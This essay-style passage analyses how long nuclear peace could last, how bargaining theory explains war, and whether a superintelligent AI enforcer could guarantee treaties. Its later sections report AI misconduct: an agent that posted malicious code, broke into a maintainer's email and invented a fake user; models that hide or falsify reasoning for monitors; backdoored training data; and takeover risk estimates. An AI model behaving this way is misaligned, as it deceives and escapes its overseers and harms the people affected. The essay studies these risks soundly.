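| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | October 1972 to June 2002 (30 years) | The United States withdrew to build such defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | June 1988 to August 2019 (31 years) | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
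| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | February 2011 to February 2026 (15 years) | It expired three years after Russia suspended its participation |

The treaties lasted 25 years on average, so covering 500 years would take about twenty in a row. If governments had a 90 per cent chance of replacing each one in time, the chance of an unbroken series would be about 14 per cent.

Some agreements last much longer. The 1817 limit on Great Lakes warships is more than 200 years old, and the treaty that keeps weapons out of Antarctica has been in force since 1961. But the Great Lakes agreement lasted because Britain and the United States became friends, and no country badly wanted to put missiles in Antarctica. The treaties that ended had limited weapons that a great power came to want. Deudney also blames the pace of invention, which makes every agreement outdated.

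Treaties also depend on who holds office. New START almost ended in 2021. Russia rejected President Trump's terms for a short extension, and the two governments agreed to a full five-year extension only after President Biden took office, about two weeks before the deadline. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year without inspections. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

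Over 500 years, at least one reckless leader is likely. If the three great powers each change leaders every ten years on average, they will have about 150 leaders in that time. If only one in a hundred is reckless enough to abandon the restraints, the chance of at least one such leader is 78 per cent. Lasting institutions therefore have to limit what such a leader can do. Requiring a second person's consent to a launch would help, although 8 per cent of experts in the survey thought that ending the American president's sole authority would raise the risk, partly by slowing the response to an attack.

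Since 1900, Russia's whole system of government has also changed twice, in 1917 and 1991, as has China's, in 1912 and 1949. The Soviet collapse left nuclear weapons in four new countries, and three of them gave theirs up within five years. This is some of the best evidence that people can manage such a change safely, but it is a single case, and the old government fell with little fighting.

### What durability would require

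Peace could last for 500 years without any one treaty or government lasting that long, if people quickly repaired or replaced those that failed. Suppose that working institutions keep the annual risk at 0.01 per cent and that it returns to 0.25 per cent whenever they lapse. To keep the average at 0.02 per cent, they could be out of action for only about one year in 24. If each set of agreements lasted 25 years, governments would have about 13 months to replace it. By December 2026, ten months had passed since New START expired.

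Several separate restraints would be safer than one. If three restraints each lapsed a fifth of the time, independently, all three would be missing less than 1 per cent of the time. In practice, one dispute can end several of them at once. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists thinks governments can probably no longer keep arms control separate from their other disputes.

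The most durable measures are therefore those a state can maintain without its rival's cooperation. It can protect enough of its forces to wait out a false alarm, require more than one person to approve a launch, and look for faults in its own systems. It can also use satellites and AI software to monitor a rival's bases after on-site inspections end, though these tools may miss small breaches. American officials could say only that Russia may have slightly exceeded New START's warhead limit during parts of 2024.

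These measures could plausibly cut the risk by half or three-quarters. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 per cent a year is right, that would give a good chance of 500 years without a nuclear catastrophe, as long as later governments keep the measures in place. If the median expert's estimate of 0.25 per cent is right, the risk would have to fall by more than nine-tenths, and nothing in the survey comes close to that. A cut that large would probably require the United States, China and Russia to stop seeing one another as possible enemies. Britain and the United States have managed this for more than a century, but no group that included all the great powers of its time has done so for 500 years.

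## What could a superintelligent guarantor do that treaties cannot?

If the great powers remain rivals, they will need agreements that hold even when one side would gain by breaking them. Treaties can't ensure this, because there is no authority above the states to enforce them. How much a guarantor would add depends on why states go to war over disputes they could have settled.

### Why rational states fight

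War destroys lives and money, and often part of whatever the two sides are fighting over, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, says the central puzzle about war is why it happens anyway. Expecting to gain more than it lost doesn't explain why a government fought, because it would have gained even more by getting the same result without fighting.

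Suppose Northland and Southland dispute territory worth 100. Northland has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to Northland and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to Southland. Any split that gives Northland between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. The range is 20 wide because peace saves the two sides a combined 20.

One reason states miss such a deal is hidden information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff. Northland might believe it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while Southland believes its own chance is 60 per cent. Northland would then refuse anything below 70 and Southland anything below 50, so no division of 100 would satisfy both.

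Something like this happened before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan easier to defeat. Russia therefore kept refusing to compromise.

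The other main reason is the commitment problem, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly often learn to cooperate, but repetition doesn't help here, because the first betrayal kills the victim.

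Some disputes are also over things that seem impossible to divide, such as which prince should sit on a throne. Fearon finds this a less convincing explanation for war, because one side can usually pay the other or the two can draw lots. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these disputes are commitment problems too, because both sides would prefer some agreement to a war but can't rely on each other to keep it.

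### A deal that both sides want and cannot make

A commitment problem can cause war even when both governments know everything about each other. Suppose the territory is worth 100 in each of two decades, and a war now would settle who gets it in both. Southland has an 80 per cent chance of winning today, but Northland is growing quickly, so Southland's chance will fall to 20 per cent in the second decade. A war in either decade would cost each side 10.

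| Outcome | Worth to Southland | Worth to Northland |
|---|---|---|
| War now, over both decades | 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 | 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 |
| War later, over the second decade only | 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 |
| The most generous peace Northland will keep | 100 + 30 = 130 | 0 + 70 = 70 |
| An enforced deal: Southland gets 100, then 60 | 160 | 40 |

To avoid a war now, Northland could let Southland have the whole territory for the first decade. But in the second decade Northland will be able to get 70 by fighting, so it won't settle for less, which leaves Southland at most 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to Southland. War is worth 150, so Southland attacks.

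Any enforceable deal that gave Southland a total between 150 and 170 would leave both countries better off than war would. The deal in the last row gives each of them 10 more than war. They can't make this deal on their own, because Northland would break it in the second decade.

Southland attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept once Northland was stronger, not out of fear that Northland will invade later. Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the amount peace saves. Here the amount Northland can secure by fighting rises from 30 to 70, a shift of 40, while avoiding a war saves only 20.

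The same condition applies to disputes over land that makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more concessions, and the Soviet Union attacked.

Northland and Southland could keep the peace without a guarantor if power shifted less. If Southland's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, peace could be worth up to 160 to it. They could also keep the peace if a war would do more than 20 worth of damage to each side. Nuclear deterrence works this second way, by threatening damage that would outweigh almost any prize. A guarantor would therefore add most where a government thought it could win with little damage to itself, either by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons first or by keeping the war conventional.

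Fear of a rival's growth has influenced wars. German leaders in 1914 expected Russia to become much stronger and to support Slav nationalism in the Balkans, which threatened their Austrian ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He thinks this probably made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it alone caused the First World War.

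Better information would not have prevented the Second World War either. According to Powell, the British government became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, adds that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 onward largely because they didn't believe any deal with Hitler would be enforceable.

He also points out a weakness in the theory, which is that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements even though the two sides have good reason to distrust each other. States can therefore sometimes solve a commitment problem themselves. A theory in which every unenforced deal is worthless would predict far more war than there is.

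### Arbiter, monitor and enforcer

A guarantor could do three separate jobs, and they require very different amounts of power.

| Role | Job | What states must hand over | Effect in the two-decade example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | Propose terms | Secrets about their strength and aims | Finds the split of 160 and 40 |
| Monitor | Report breaches | Access to their forces and factories | Tells Southland about a breach it is too weak to punish |
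| Enforcer | Make breaches unprofitable | Control over enough force to do so | Makes Northland keep the deal |

An arbiter could have helped in 1904, when Japan could have shown it the war plan in confidence and the arbiter could have told Russia only that the odds were close to even. An arbiter could also settle disputes between governments with completely incompatible goals by proposing a lottery weighted by their strength. Both governments should prefer the lottery to fighting, unless one of them values the other's suffering for its own sake, but somebody would have to make the loser accept the result.

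A monitor is enough if it can discover a breach while the victim can still respond, as with arms treaties. It would not be enough in the two-decade example, because the breach comes after the balance of power has changed and Southland already knows it is coming.

An enforcer would have to make keeping the deal better for Northland than breaking it. Under the deal, Northland gets 40 in the second decade. It could get 70 by fighting and up to 90 by threatening war, because Southland would accept as little as 10 to avoid one. A penalty of more than 50 would therefore stop Northland if the enforcer was certain to impose it.

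The enforcer could deter Northland without being stronger than both countries together. If it could help Southland enough to reduce Northland's chance of victory from 80 to 50 per cent, a war would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to Northland, no more than the deal already gives it. Alliances try to do the same thing, but when war comes, an ally can decide that the fight isn't worth it.

Nuclear weapons make enforcement much harder because an outside force can't safely punish a state that can destroy cities in return. Its threat to punish may be no more believable than the promise it is meant to protect. An enforcer would need to control the great powers' nuclear weapons or be able to stop them from working. If it depended on collecting the warheads, it would face the same problem as abolition, since a few dozen hidden warheads could be decisive.

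### How AI could take the job

Some writers on AI argue that advanced systems could enforce agreements on the great powers, which the Security Council can't do. Their argument has five steps:

1. Each great power comes to rely on very capable AI to run its economy and armed forces.
2. These systems work out a deal that leaves each side better off than a war or an endless arms race.
3. They inspect one another, or jointly train a new AI that both sides have reason to trust.
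4. The new AI takes control of the decisive weapons and follows rules that the parties agreed on.
5. It goes on following those rules after the balance of power has changed.

Mutual inspection is possible in principle because an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which others can copy and study, as nobody can do with a president's mind. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, suggests that AIs might read each other's minds to check for honesty, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or oversee the construction of a third AI together. But it offers these as reasons why AIs might respect each other's property and ignore ours. Even if the AIs trust each other, the deal works only if the governments trust them too.

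An enforcer would also let states spend less on arms. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state fights because eliminating a threat looks cheaper than deterring it forever. A country that spends 3 per cent of its income each year deterring a rival spends a full year's income every 33 years. If both sides could safely stop, the savings would give them another reason to accept the deal.

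### One authority, for a very long time

An AI that held all the decisive weapons would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) quotes Bostrom's description of a singleton as "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". By this definition, a singleton could be a government or an AI, and it needn't control anything else. Zweibelson describes something much broader, with total control of human civilisation. A guarantor of peace could in principle stop wars and leave taxes, schools and elections to others, though only its own rules would limit it to that.

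A singleton could also appear without any agreement, if one country's AI advanced so quickly that no other country could resist it. That would be closer to conquest than to a treaty. Zweibelson warns that a singleton might end war or trigger a catastrophic new one between those who had it and those still trying to build their own.

People disagree about whether the world is heading towards a single power. A comment on *Pause at least after unipolarity* cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that this outcome may seem natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. A reply maintains that the long-term trend of history is towards a single power.

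An AI enforcer that took power could last much longer than any human institution. Governments change because officials die, retire, take bribes or lose interest in what the founders wanted. Software can keep an exact copy of its original rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals almost perfectly, and that institutions built on it could probably pursue those goals for millions of years.

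Redundancy explains much of this. Suppose seven copies of the enforcer run in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of becoming corrupted, and engineers or other copies repair any damage at the end of each year. If the copies decide by majority vote, the system fails only when at least four are corrupted in the same year, which has a chance of about one in three million.

However, this calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If the original model misinterprets a rule, all seven copies will make the same mistake and vote for the wrong action. Copying protects an enforcer against damage and drift but also preserves any mistakes its builders made, so indefinite stability is valuable only if they got the rules and the model right the first time.

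### Checking what the enforcer will do

The two governments would have to know how the enforcer would behave in situations that had never happened. They couldn't learn this by reading its weights, because nobody can yet predict a large model's behaviour from its weights the way an engineer can predict a bridge's strength from its plans.

Testing helps, but the enforcer would have to meet a very high standard. Suppose it makes ten serious decisions a year, and the states want the chance of a bad one to stay below 0.02 per cent a year, the level needed for five fairly safe centuries. It can make at most one bad decision in 50,000. Engineers would need about 150,000 realistic tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that. A computer could simulate that many crises, but a capable model might recognise a simulation and behave better in it than it would with real weapons. Simulations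 also cannot include technologies that people will invent in two hundred years.

Other AI systems could search for problems that people would miss. The governments would then have to verify those systems, and whatever they used to verify them. At some point they would have to accept a system they had not fully checked.

Southland should accept the deal if it is at least 80 per cent confident that the enforcer will work. If the enforcer works, Southland gets 160. If the enforcer does nothing when Northland breaks the deal, Southland still gets 100 from the first decade and at least 10 from the second, for a total of at least 110. War now is worth 150, which equals the deal's expected value at 80 per cent confidence if that total is 110 (0.8 × 160 + 0.2 × 110 = 150).

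That threshold is far easier to reach than one bad decision in 50,000, which helps explain why supporters are optimistic. But the calculation holds only if an enforcer that fails does nothing. Confidence of 80 per cent would be far too low if the other 20 per cent included the possibility that the enforcer would use its weapons against both countries.

### Sabotage by one of the parties

Each side would also worry that the other had tampered with the enforcer during its construction. Northland's engineers might add training data that taught the model to ignore one particular kind of Northland attack. The model could pass every ordinary test, because only Northland would know what activated the hidden behaviour. A rival might also tamper with the chips, the software that loads the model or the sensors it relies on.

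Training the guarantor jointly would make it harder for either side to rig it secretly. Both sides could examine all the data, repeat parts of the training on their own computers and compare the results. They could keep the weights in joint custody, so that neither could change them alone. They could also invite other countries to look for hidden behaviour, since those countries would suffer from a nuclear war too.

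Another safeguard would be to have each side build an enforcer and require both enforcers to agree before either used force. Northland could then never cause an attack on Southland by sabotaging its own model. But the sabotage could block any action against Northland, giving it the same kind of veto that makes the Security Council powerless against great powers. If either enforcer could act alone, sabotaging one would be enough to start a war. A single jointly built model avoids the choice between requiring agreement and letting either enforcer act alone, but both countries then depend on having caught every flaw in it.

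### Persuading leaders to hand over force

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms for putting nuclear weapons under an international authority. Supporters of an AI enforcer think future leaders might be more willing to agree because they will already depend on AI to run their armed forces, and the systems they trust every day would explain to them why the deal was better than a war.

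A leader who relies on an AI that follows orders gives up no power, but an enforcer would have to be able to refuse that leader's orders and act against the leader's own country. A cautious president might also doubt the impartiality of an AI adviser that recommended handing power to another AI.

States have sometimes created an authority above themselves. The American states gave a federal government control of most of their military power, and the members of the European Union gave up part of their sovereignty. Neither case is close to what an AI enforcer would require. EU members kept their own armies, and the American states fought a civil war 72 years after their federal government began.

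Governments could start by giving an AI smaller roles. It might first suggest terms in a trade dispute, then monitor a demilitarised border, and later control a few weapons that protected satellites. Each success would make the next step easier to accept. The final step would still be different in kind, because after it no great power could stop cooperating and rely on its own forces. A good record in smaller roles would show little about what the AI would do once nobody could overrule it.

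Leaders may also have private reasons to refuse an enforcer. Fearon deliberately leaves out governments that enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Powell shows how a faction could choose war because winning would help it stay in office, even if the country would do better with a deal. Once it existed, an enforcer could keep leaders from gaining by such wars, but those leaders would have no reason to create it.

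Governments show little sign of moving toward shared control of weapons. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little prospect of an AI arms control agreement. Washington and Beijing have since announced an AI dialogue, but that is still very far from sharing control of weapons.

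### The dangerous years before a deal

AI might eventually enforce a deal, but it could first make war more likely. A fast-growing state is hard to make peace with because it will soon be much more powerful, and AI could speed up that growth. If Southland's chance of winning in the second decade fell to zero instead of 20 per cent, the best peace it could expect would be worth 110 rather than 130. A war would then have to cost each side at least 30, rather than 20, to deter Southland from attacking at once.

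*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to a race for superintelligence. Its author thinks a country that developed one alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Other countries could not then constrain it or rely on its earlier promises, so they might attack before it gained that advantage. Hidden information would add to the danger, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which programs it is running or how capable they are.

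Higher stakes also give governments more reason to negotiate. A state that expects to be helpless within a year should accept almost any deal it can rely on, and its rival should offer one to avoid being attacked. Whether they reach an agreement or go to war depends on whether a trustworthy way to enforce promises arrives before one side gains an advantage that makes them unenforceable. The bargaining theory does not predict which is more likely to come first. The worst sequence would be for AI to shift power rapidly for several years before anyone knew how to verify that an enforcer could be trusted.

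*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a way to extend enforcement back into that period. Governments would publicly agree that anyone who broke an AI treaty should lose more than they gained. If a state then broke the treaty and built a superintelligence, the AI would know what humanity wanted it to do about the breach. This could deter a state that expected its AI to care about such an agreement. A state planning to cheat would try to train its AI not to care, so the proposal works only if such training is hard.

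A state could also limit itself without creating a guarantor. Fearon points out that a rising power may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In the example, Northland could prevent the war by permanently limiting its forces so that Southland's chance of winning never fell below 40 per cent.

*Tom Davidson's Shortform* similarly suggests that countries unlikely to lead in AI should use their economic and military leverage, while they have it, to ensure that American or Chinese superintelligence will refuse to help its own government disempower them. The leading state would keep its army and its AI, but could not use the AI for conquest. This would require much less of the great powers than disarmament. The other countries would still have to check that the AI would really refuse, and that the leading state wasn't secretly training a second model that wouldn't.

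### How intelligent would it have to be?

Some of a guarantor's work does not require superintelligence. Ordinary image-recognition software can already help monitor missile bases, and an arbiter would need to be about as good as a skilled diplomat with access to both sides' secrets. Even some supporters of an AI enforcer think very many AIs with roughly human abilities might suffice, provided they were extremely trustworthy and the alternative was bad enough.

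On this view, reliability is harder to find than intelligence. An international force of human soldiers would be clever enough to guard the world's nuclear weapons, but each great power would suspect that some of the guards were loyal to a rival. AI guards would have no national loyalty unless someone had secretly built it in, and they would not retire or grow bored. But they would share any faults in the model they were all built on, so they would not be independent safeguards, however many there were.

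Greater intelligence becomes more useful as the rules get harder to apply. Counting warheads is simple, but deciding whether a new biology laboratory or a cyberattack on a power station breaks a peace agreement requires judgement. Over several centuries, most of the hard cases would involve things the original negotiators had never heard of. A simple enforcer would be easier to check but also easier to evade. A more intelligent one could deal with new kinds of cheating, but only if its makers let it interpret the rules, which would leave the parties less sure what they had agreed to.

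An enforcer also has to outmatch its most capable challenger, so how intelligent it must be depends on what states can build. If a state secretly developed a superintelligence, an enforcer with human-level abilities would probably lose to it. If nobody had one, a less capable enforcer might be strong enough, but keeping the peace would then include preventing anyone from building one.

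## Would such a guarantor be safer than the wars it prevents?

A guarantor strong enough to stop the great powers from fighting would be too strong for anyone to control. It might pursue goals other than peace. The attempt to build it might start the war it was meant to prevent. Even if it worked as planned, it might preserve an unjust order forever.

### If it does not want what its builders wanted

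Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers can't simply write goals into a model. They reward it for doing well on tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. Paul Christiano, who pioneered one of these training methods, warned in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that this teaches a model to get high scores rather than to help people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one of his examples, from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent broke into his email and invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable.

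Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in its current models, and that if it existed, catastrophe would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". But the company raised its overall rating of the danger from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary.

Three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on what Anthropic had written.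 In November, METR reviewed another part of the report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again judged the risk low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

None of this reassurance would apply to a guarantor. It would have to be extremely capable, so limited abilities could not keep it safe. People who could not overrule it also could not correct its mistakes, so its goals would be the only safeguard left.

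Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, but neither company denied the problem in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

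Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warns of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including an American president, can stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Speaking for himself and not the board, he also put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

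These numbers are one well-informed person's judgement. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to seize control. The numbers also describe the present commercial race, and a guarantor that governments built slowly and together might be much safer. But even a perfect guarantor would meet half of Christiano's definition of a takeover, because nobody could stop it, and its safety would depend entirely on its goals.

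A misaligned system might be hard to stop even before it controlled any weapons. Christiano expects it could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. The public might not know whether to blame the AI or a government abusing it. Rival great powers would be especially easy to confuse, since each already suspects the other.

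The commitment problem would also return in a new form, because governments that could not trust each other's promises would all depend on a promise from the guarantor that none of them could enforce. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining theory to conflicts between people and AIs of roughly human power. As with rival states, neither side can rely on a deal if the balance of power keeps shifting, here because the AIs keep getting stronger. Goldstein leaves out AIs that are far stronger than people, as a guarantor would be, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

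Supporters reply that alignment is a technical problem that AI can help solve. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, including violations of privacy, and for each one found a way to improve a model's benchmark scores without reducing its capabilities. This is progress on known faults, but Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better behaved or only taught them to game the benchmarks.

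In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called most models at the time "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about future ones. In September 2026 he wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

A supporter can accept all this and answer that nobody should build a guarantor with today's methods. The supporter would then need to estimate the risk of nuclear or great-power war during the wait for better methods.

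### The road there could start a war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the danger of a preventive attack on the leading country makes racing to superintelligence self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which must include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. They also assume that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, gambling that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons.

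A country racing to build a guarantor would first have to avoid a war. If it won the race, it would then have to keep control of a system that could defeat any army and that had been built in a hurry. It would also have to stop whoever ran the system from using it to rule at home. If the country had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each of these three tasks, its chance of succeeding at all of them would be 51 per cent.

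Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. The numbers below illustrate what each outcome might be worth to Northland.

| | Southland holds back | Southland races |
|---|---|---|
| Northland holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Northland races | 3 | 1 |

Northland should hold back if it thinks Southland is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, Northland would do better to race no matter what Southland did, and trust would not help. The danger of war and loss of control lowers that value from 5 to 3, so a government that dismisses those dangers will still race.

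Verification could give each side the confidence to hold back. Katzke and Futerman were hopeful about verification because they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks less likely now. The companies with the most powerful unreleased models also sell AI to the public, so an inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden project from the same firms' normal work.

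Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think states will rely on threats instead. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear deterrence doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and in the end bombing data centres. Each state expects this, so none tries. The threat would apply whether rivals feared that the state would lose control of its AI or that it would keep control and dominate them. To keep sabotage from turning into war, the scheme requires states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what is happening inside them and say clearly how they would escalate.

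Governments have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, so the case shows that a government can be tempted by a preventive attack and still hold back.

Recent security failures suggest that sabotaging an AI project would be feasible. Christiano told an interviewer that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. A government could presumably do more. But a government with enough access to damage a project could also copy it, and so might learn how to build the system it wanted to prevent.

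It would also be hard to know when to act, because nobody knows at what point an AI project becomes decisive, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. A state that acted too early would be attacking a rival's ordinary industry, and one that waited too long would fail. The sabotage might have to continue for as long as anyone kept trying to build such an AI. If there were one operation every five years, and one in a hundred led to a nuclear catastrophe, the sabotage would add 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk, nearly doubling the median expert's estimate.

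Supporters of a guarantor reply that if all the great powers built it together, none would have a reason to attack it. Elias Carayannis and John Draper proposed in 2022 that a universal peace treaty should come before superintelligence. They feared that if a superintelligence appeared while war was still normal, it might fight for one state or for itself. Their treaty would help end existing wars and prevent new ones, alongside a separate convention on cyberweapons and AI. They hoped the treaty would influence the states developing AI, and perhaps the AI itself if it valued following established rules.

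Since 1945, states have promised in the United Nations Charter not to attack each other, but some have attacked anyway. If states could rely on a peace treaty without an enforcer, they would hardly need a guarantor. A truce for the ten or twenty years of a joint project makes more sense, because it is much easier to keep than a permanent peace, especially if each side expects to gain from the result.

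The risk that building a guarantor would provoke a war does not by itself rule out building one, because the guarantor would prevent the same kind of harm. Suppose the project had a 10 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear catastrophe. That equals 42 years of ordinary risk at the median expert's rate, or 211 years at the superforecasters'. A guarantor that then kept the peace for many centuries would prevent more risk than the project had added.

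### A peace that nobody can undo

A guarantor has to enforce a particular settlement. If it had protected the borders of 1900, most of Africa and much of Asia might still be under European rule. If it froze the front lines of December 2026, Russia would keep the parts of Ukraine it has seized.

A guarantor that banned all invasions could also protect cruel governments. In 1979 Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, and Tanzanian troops overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. The guarantor would have prevented both invasions, which ended two of the most murderous regimes of the century even though the invading governments had their own motives.

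In the worst case, a single government controls the guarantor. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make an "unshakable totalitarian regime" possible. Dictatorships often fall because soldiers refuse to shoot or officials change sides, and software need not do either. Wendt expected popular resistance to make a despotic world state unstable, but resistance might be hopeless against such an enforcer. Better alignment would not help if it only made the system more obedient to the wrong people.

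Supporters have three possible answers, and each makes the guarantor less dependable:

- **Let people amend its rules.** If three-quarters of states could change them, injustices would be easier to correct, but three-quarters of states could also turn the guarantor against the rest.
- **Give it an end date.** People could then decide every fifty years whether to renew it. As the date approached, though, the commitment problem would return for any state that expected to be weaker afterwards.
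- **Limit it to nuclear weapons.** It would then leave governments, borders and revolutions alone, but it would not stop conventional wars.

Limiting the guarantor to nuclear weapons seems the least bad of these options, because it would remove most of the danger to civilisation while locking in as little as possible. Supporters can also argue that nuclear deterrence already protects bad governments. No outside power can safely overthrow North Korea's, for example. But deterrence doesn't stop North Koreans from overthrowing it themselves, and it could end if the weapons or the politics changed.

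### Comparing like with like

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000 per century. A guarantor that removed this risk would save a little every century, but humanity would have to accept the risk of building it all at once. If that one-off risk is *g* and the nuclear risk is *r* per century, the two are equal after:

*years to break even* = 100 × ln(1 − *g*) / ln(1 − *r*)

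With *g* at 10 per cent and *r* at 0.1 per cent, the answer is about 10,500 years. The table also shows the results if Ord's figure is 10 or 100 times too low.

| Existential risk from building the guarantor | Nuclear risk 0.1% per century | Nuclear risk 1% per century | Nuclear risk 10% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 100 years | 10 years |
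| 10% | 10,500 years | 1,050 years | 100 years |
| 50% | 69,000 years | 6,900 years | 660 years |

If Ord's estimate of nuclear risk is right, a guarantor with a 10 per cent chance of ruining humanity would be far more dangerous than nuclear war, even over several centuries. For the two risks to be equal over 500 years, the nuclear risk would have to be about 2 per cent per century, or 21 times his estimate. If the guarantor's risk were 1 per cent, the nuclear risk would have to be only 0.2 per cent per century.

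The last column is close to the highest figure the surveys could support. In 2022 nuclear experts put the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity at about 0.11 per cent a year, or 10 per cent per century. The existential risk would be that high only if every such war permanently ruined humanity's prospects. It would be 1 per cent if one in ten did, which is a pessimistic assumption but hard to rule out, since nobody knows how well the survivors would recover.

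Putting the more familiar estimates into this calculation would be a mistake, because they include wars that fall far short of extinction. The median expert's 0.25 per cent a year implies a 22 per cent chance this century of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as a war that kills at least 10 million people. The 10 per cent risk from a guarantor is the chance of losing everyone or nearly everything, and extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

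Someone who cares only about people now alive can compare expected deaths instead. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 10 per cent risk of it would mean 800 million expected deaths among today's 8 billion people. At the median expert's rate, wars that each kill 10 million people would cause 25,000 expected deaths a year, so they would take 32,000 years to cause as many. If famine raised each war's toll to a billion, it would take 320 years. By this measure, the case for a guarantor depends mostly on how many people would starve after a nuclear war.

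### What the comparison leaves out

The table's figures hold only if the guarantor removes all the nuclear risk and that risk would never fall by itself. If the guarantor removed only nine-tenths of the risk, the 10,500 years would become 11,700. If the risk halved every 50 years by itself, the total existential risk from nuclear war over the entire future would be about 0.07 per cent, so a guarantor with even a 1 per cent chance of disaster would never be worth building for this purpose.

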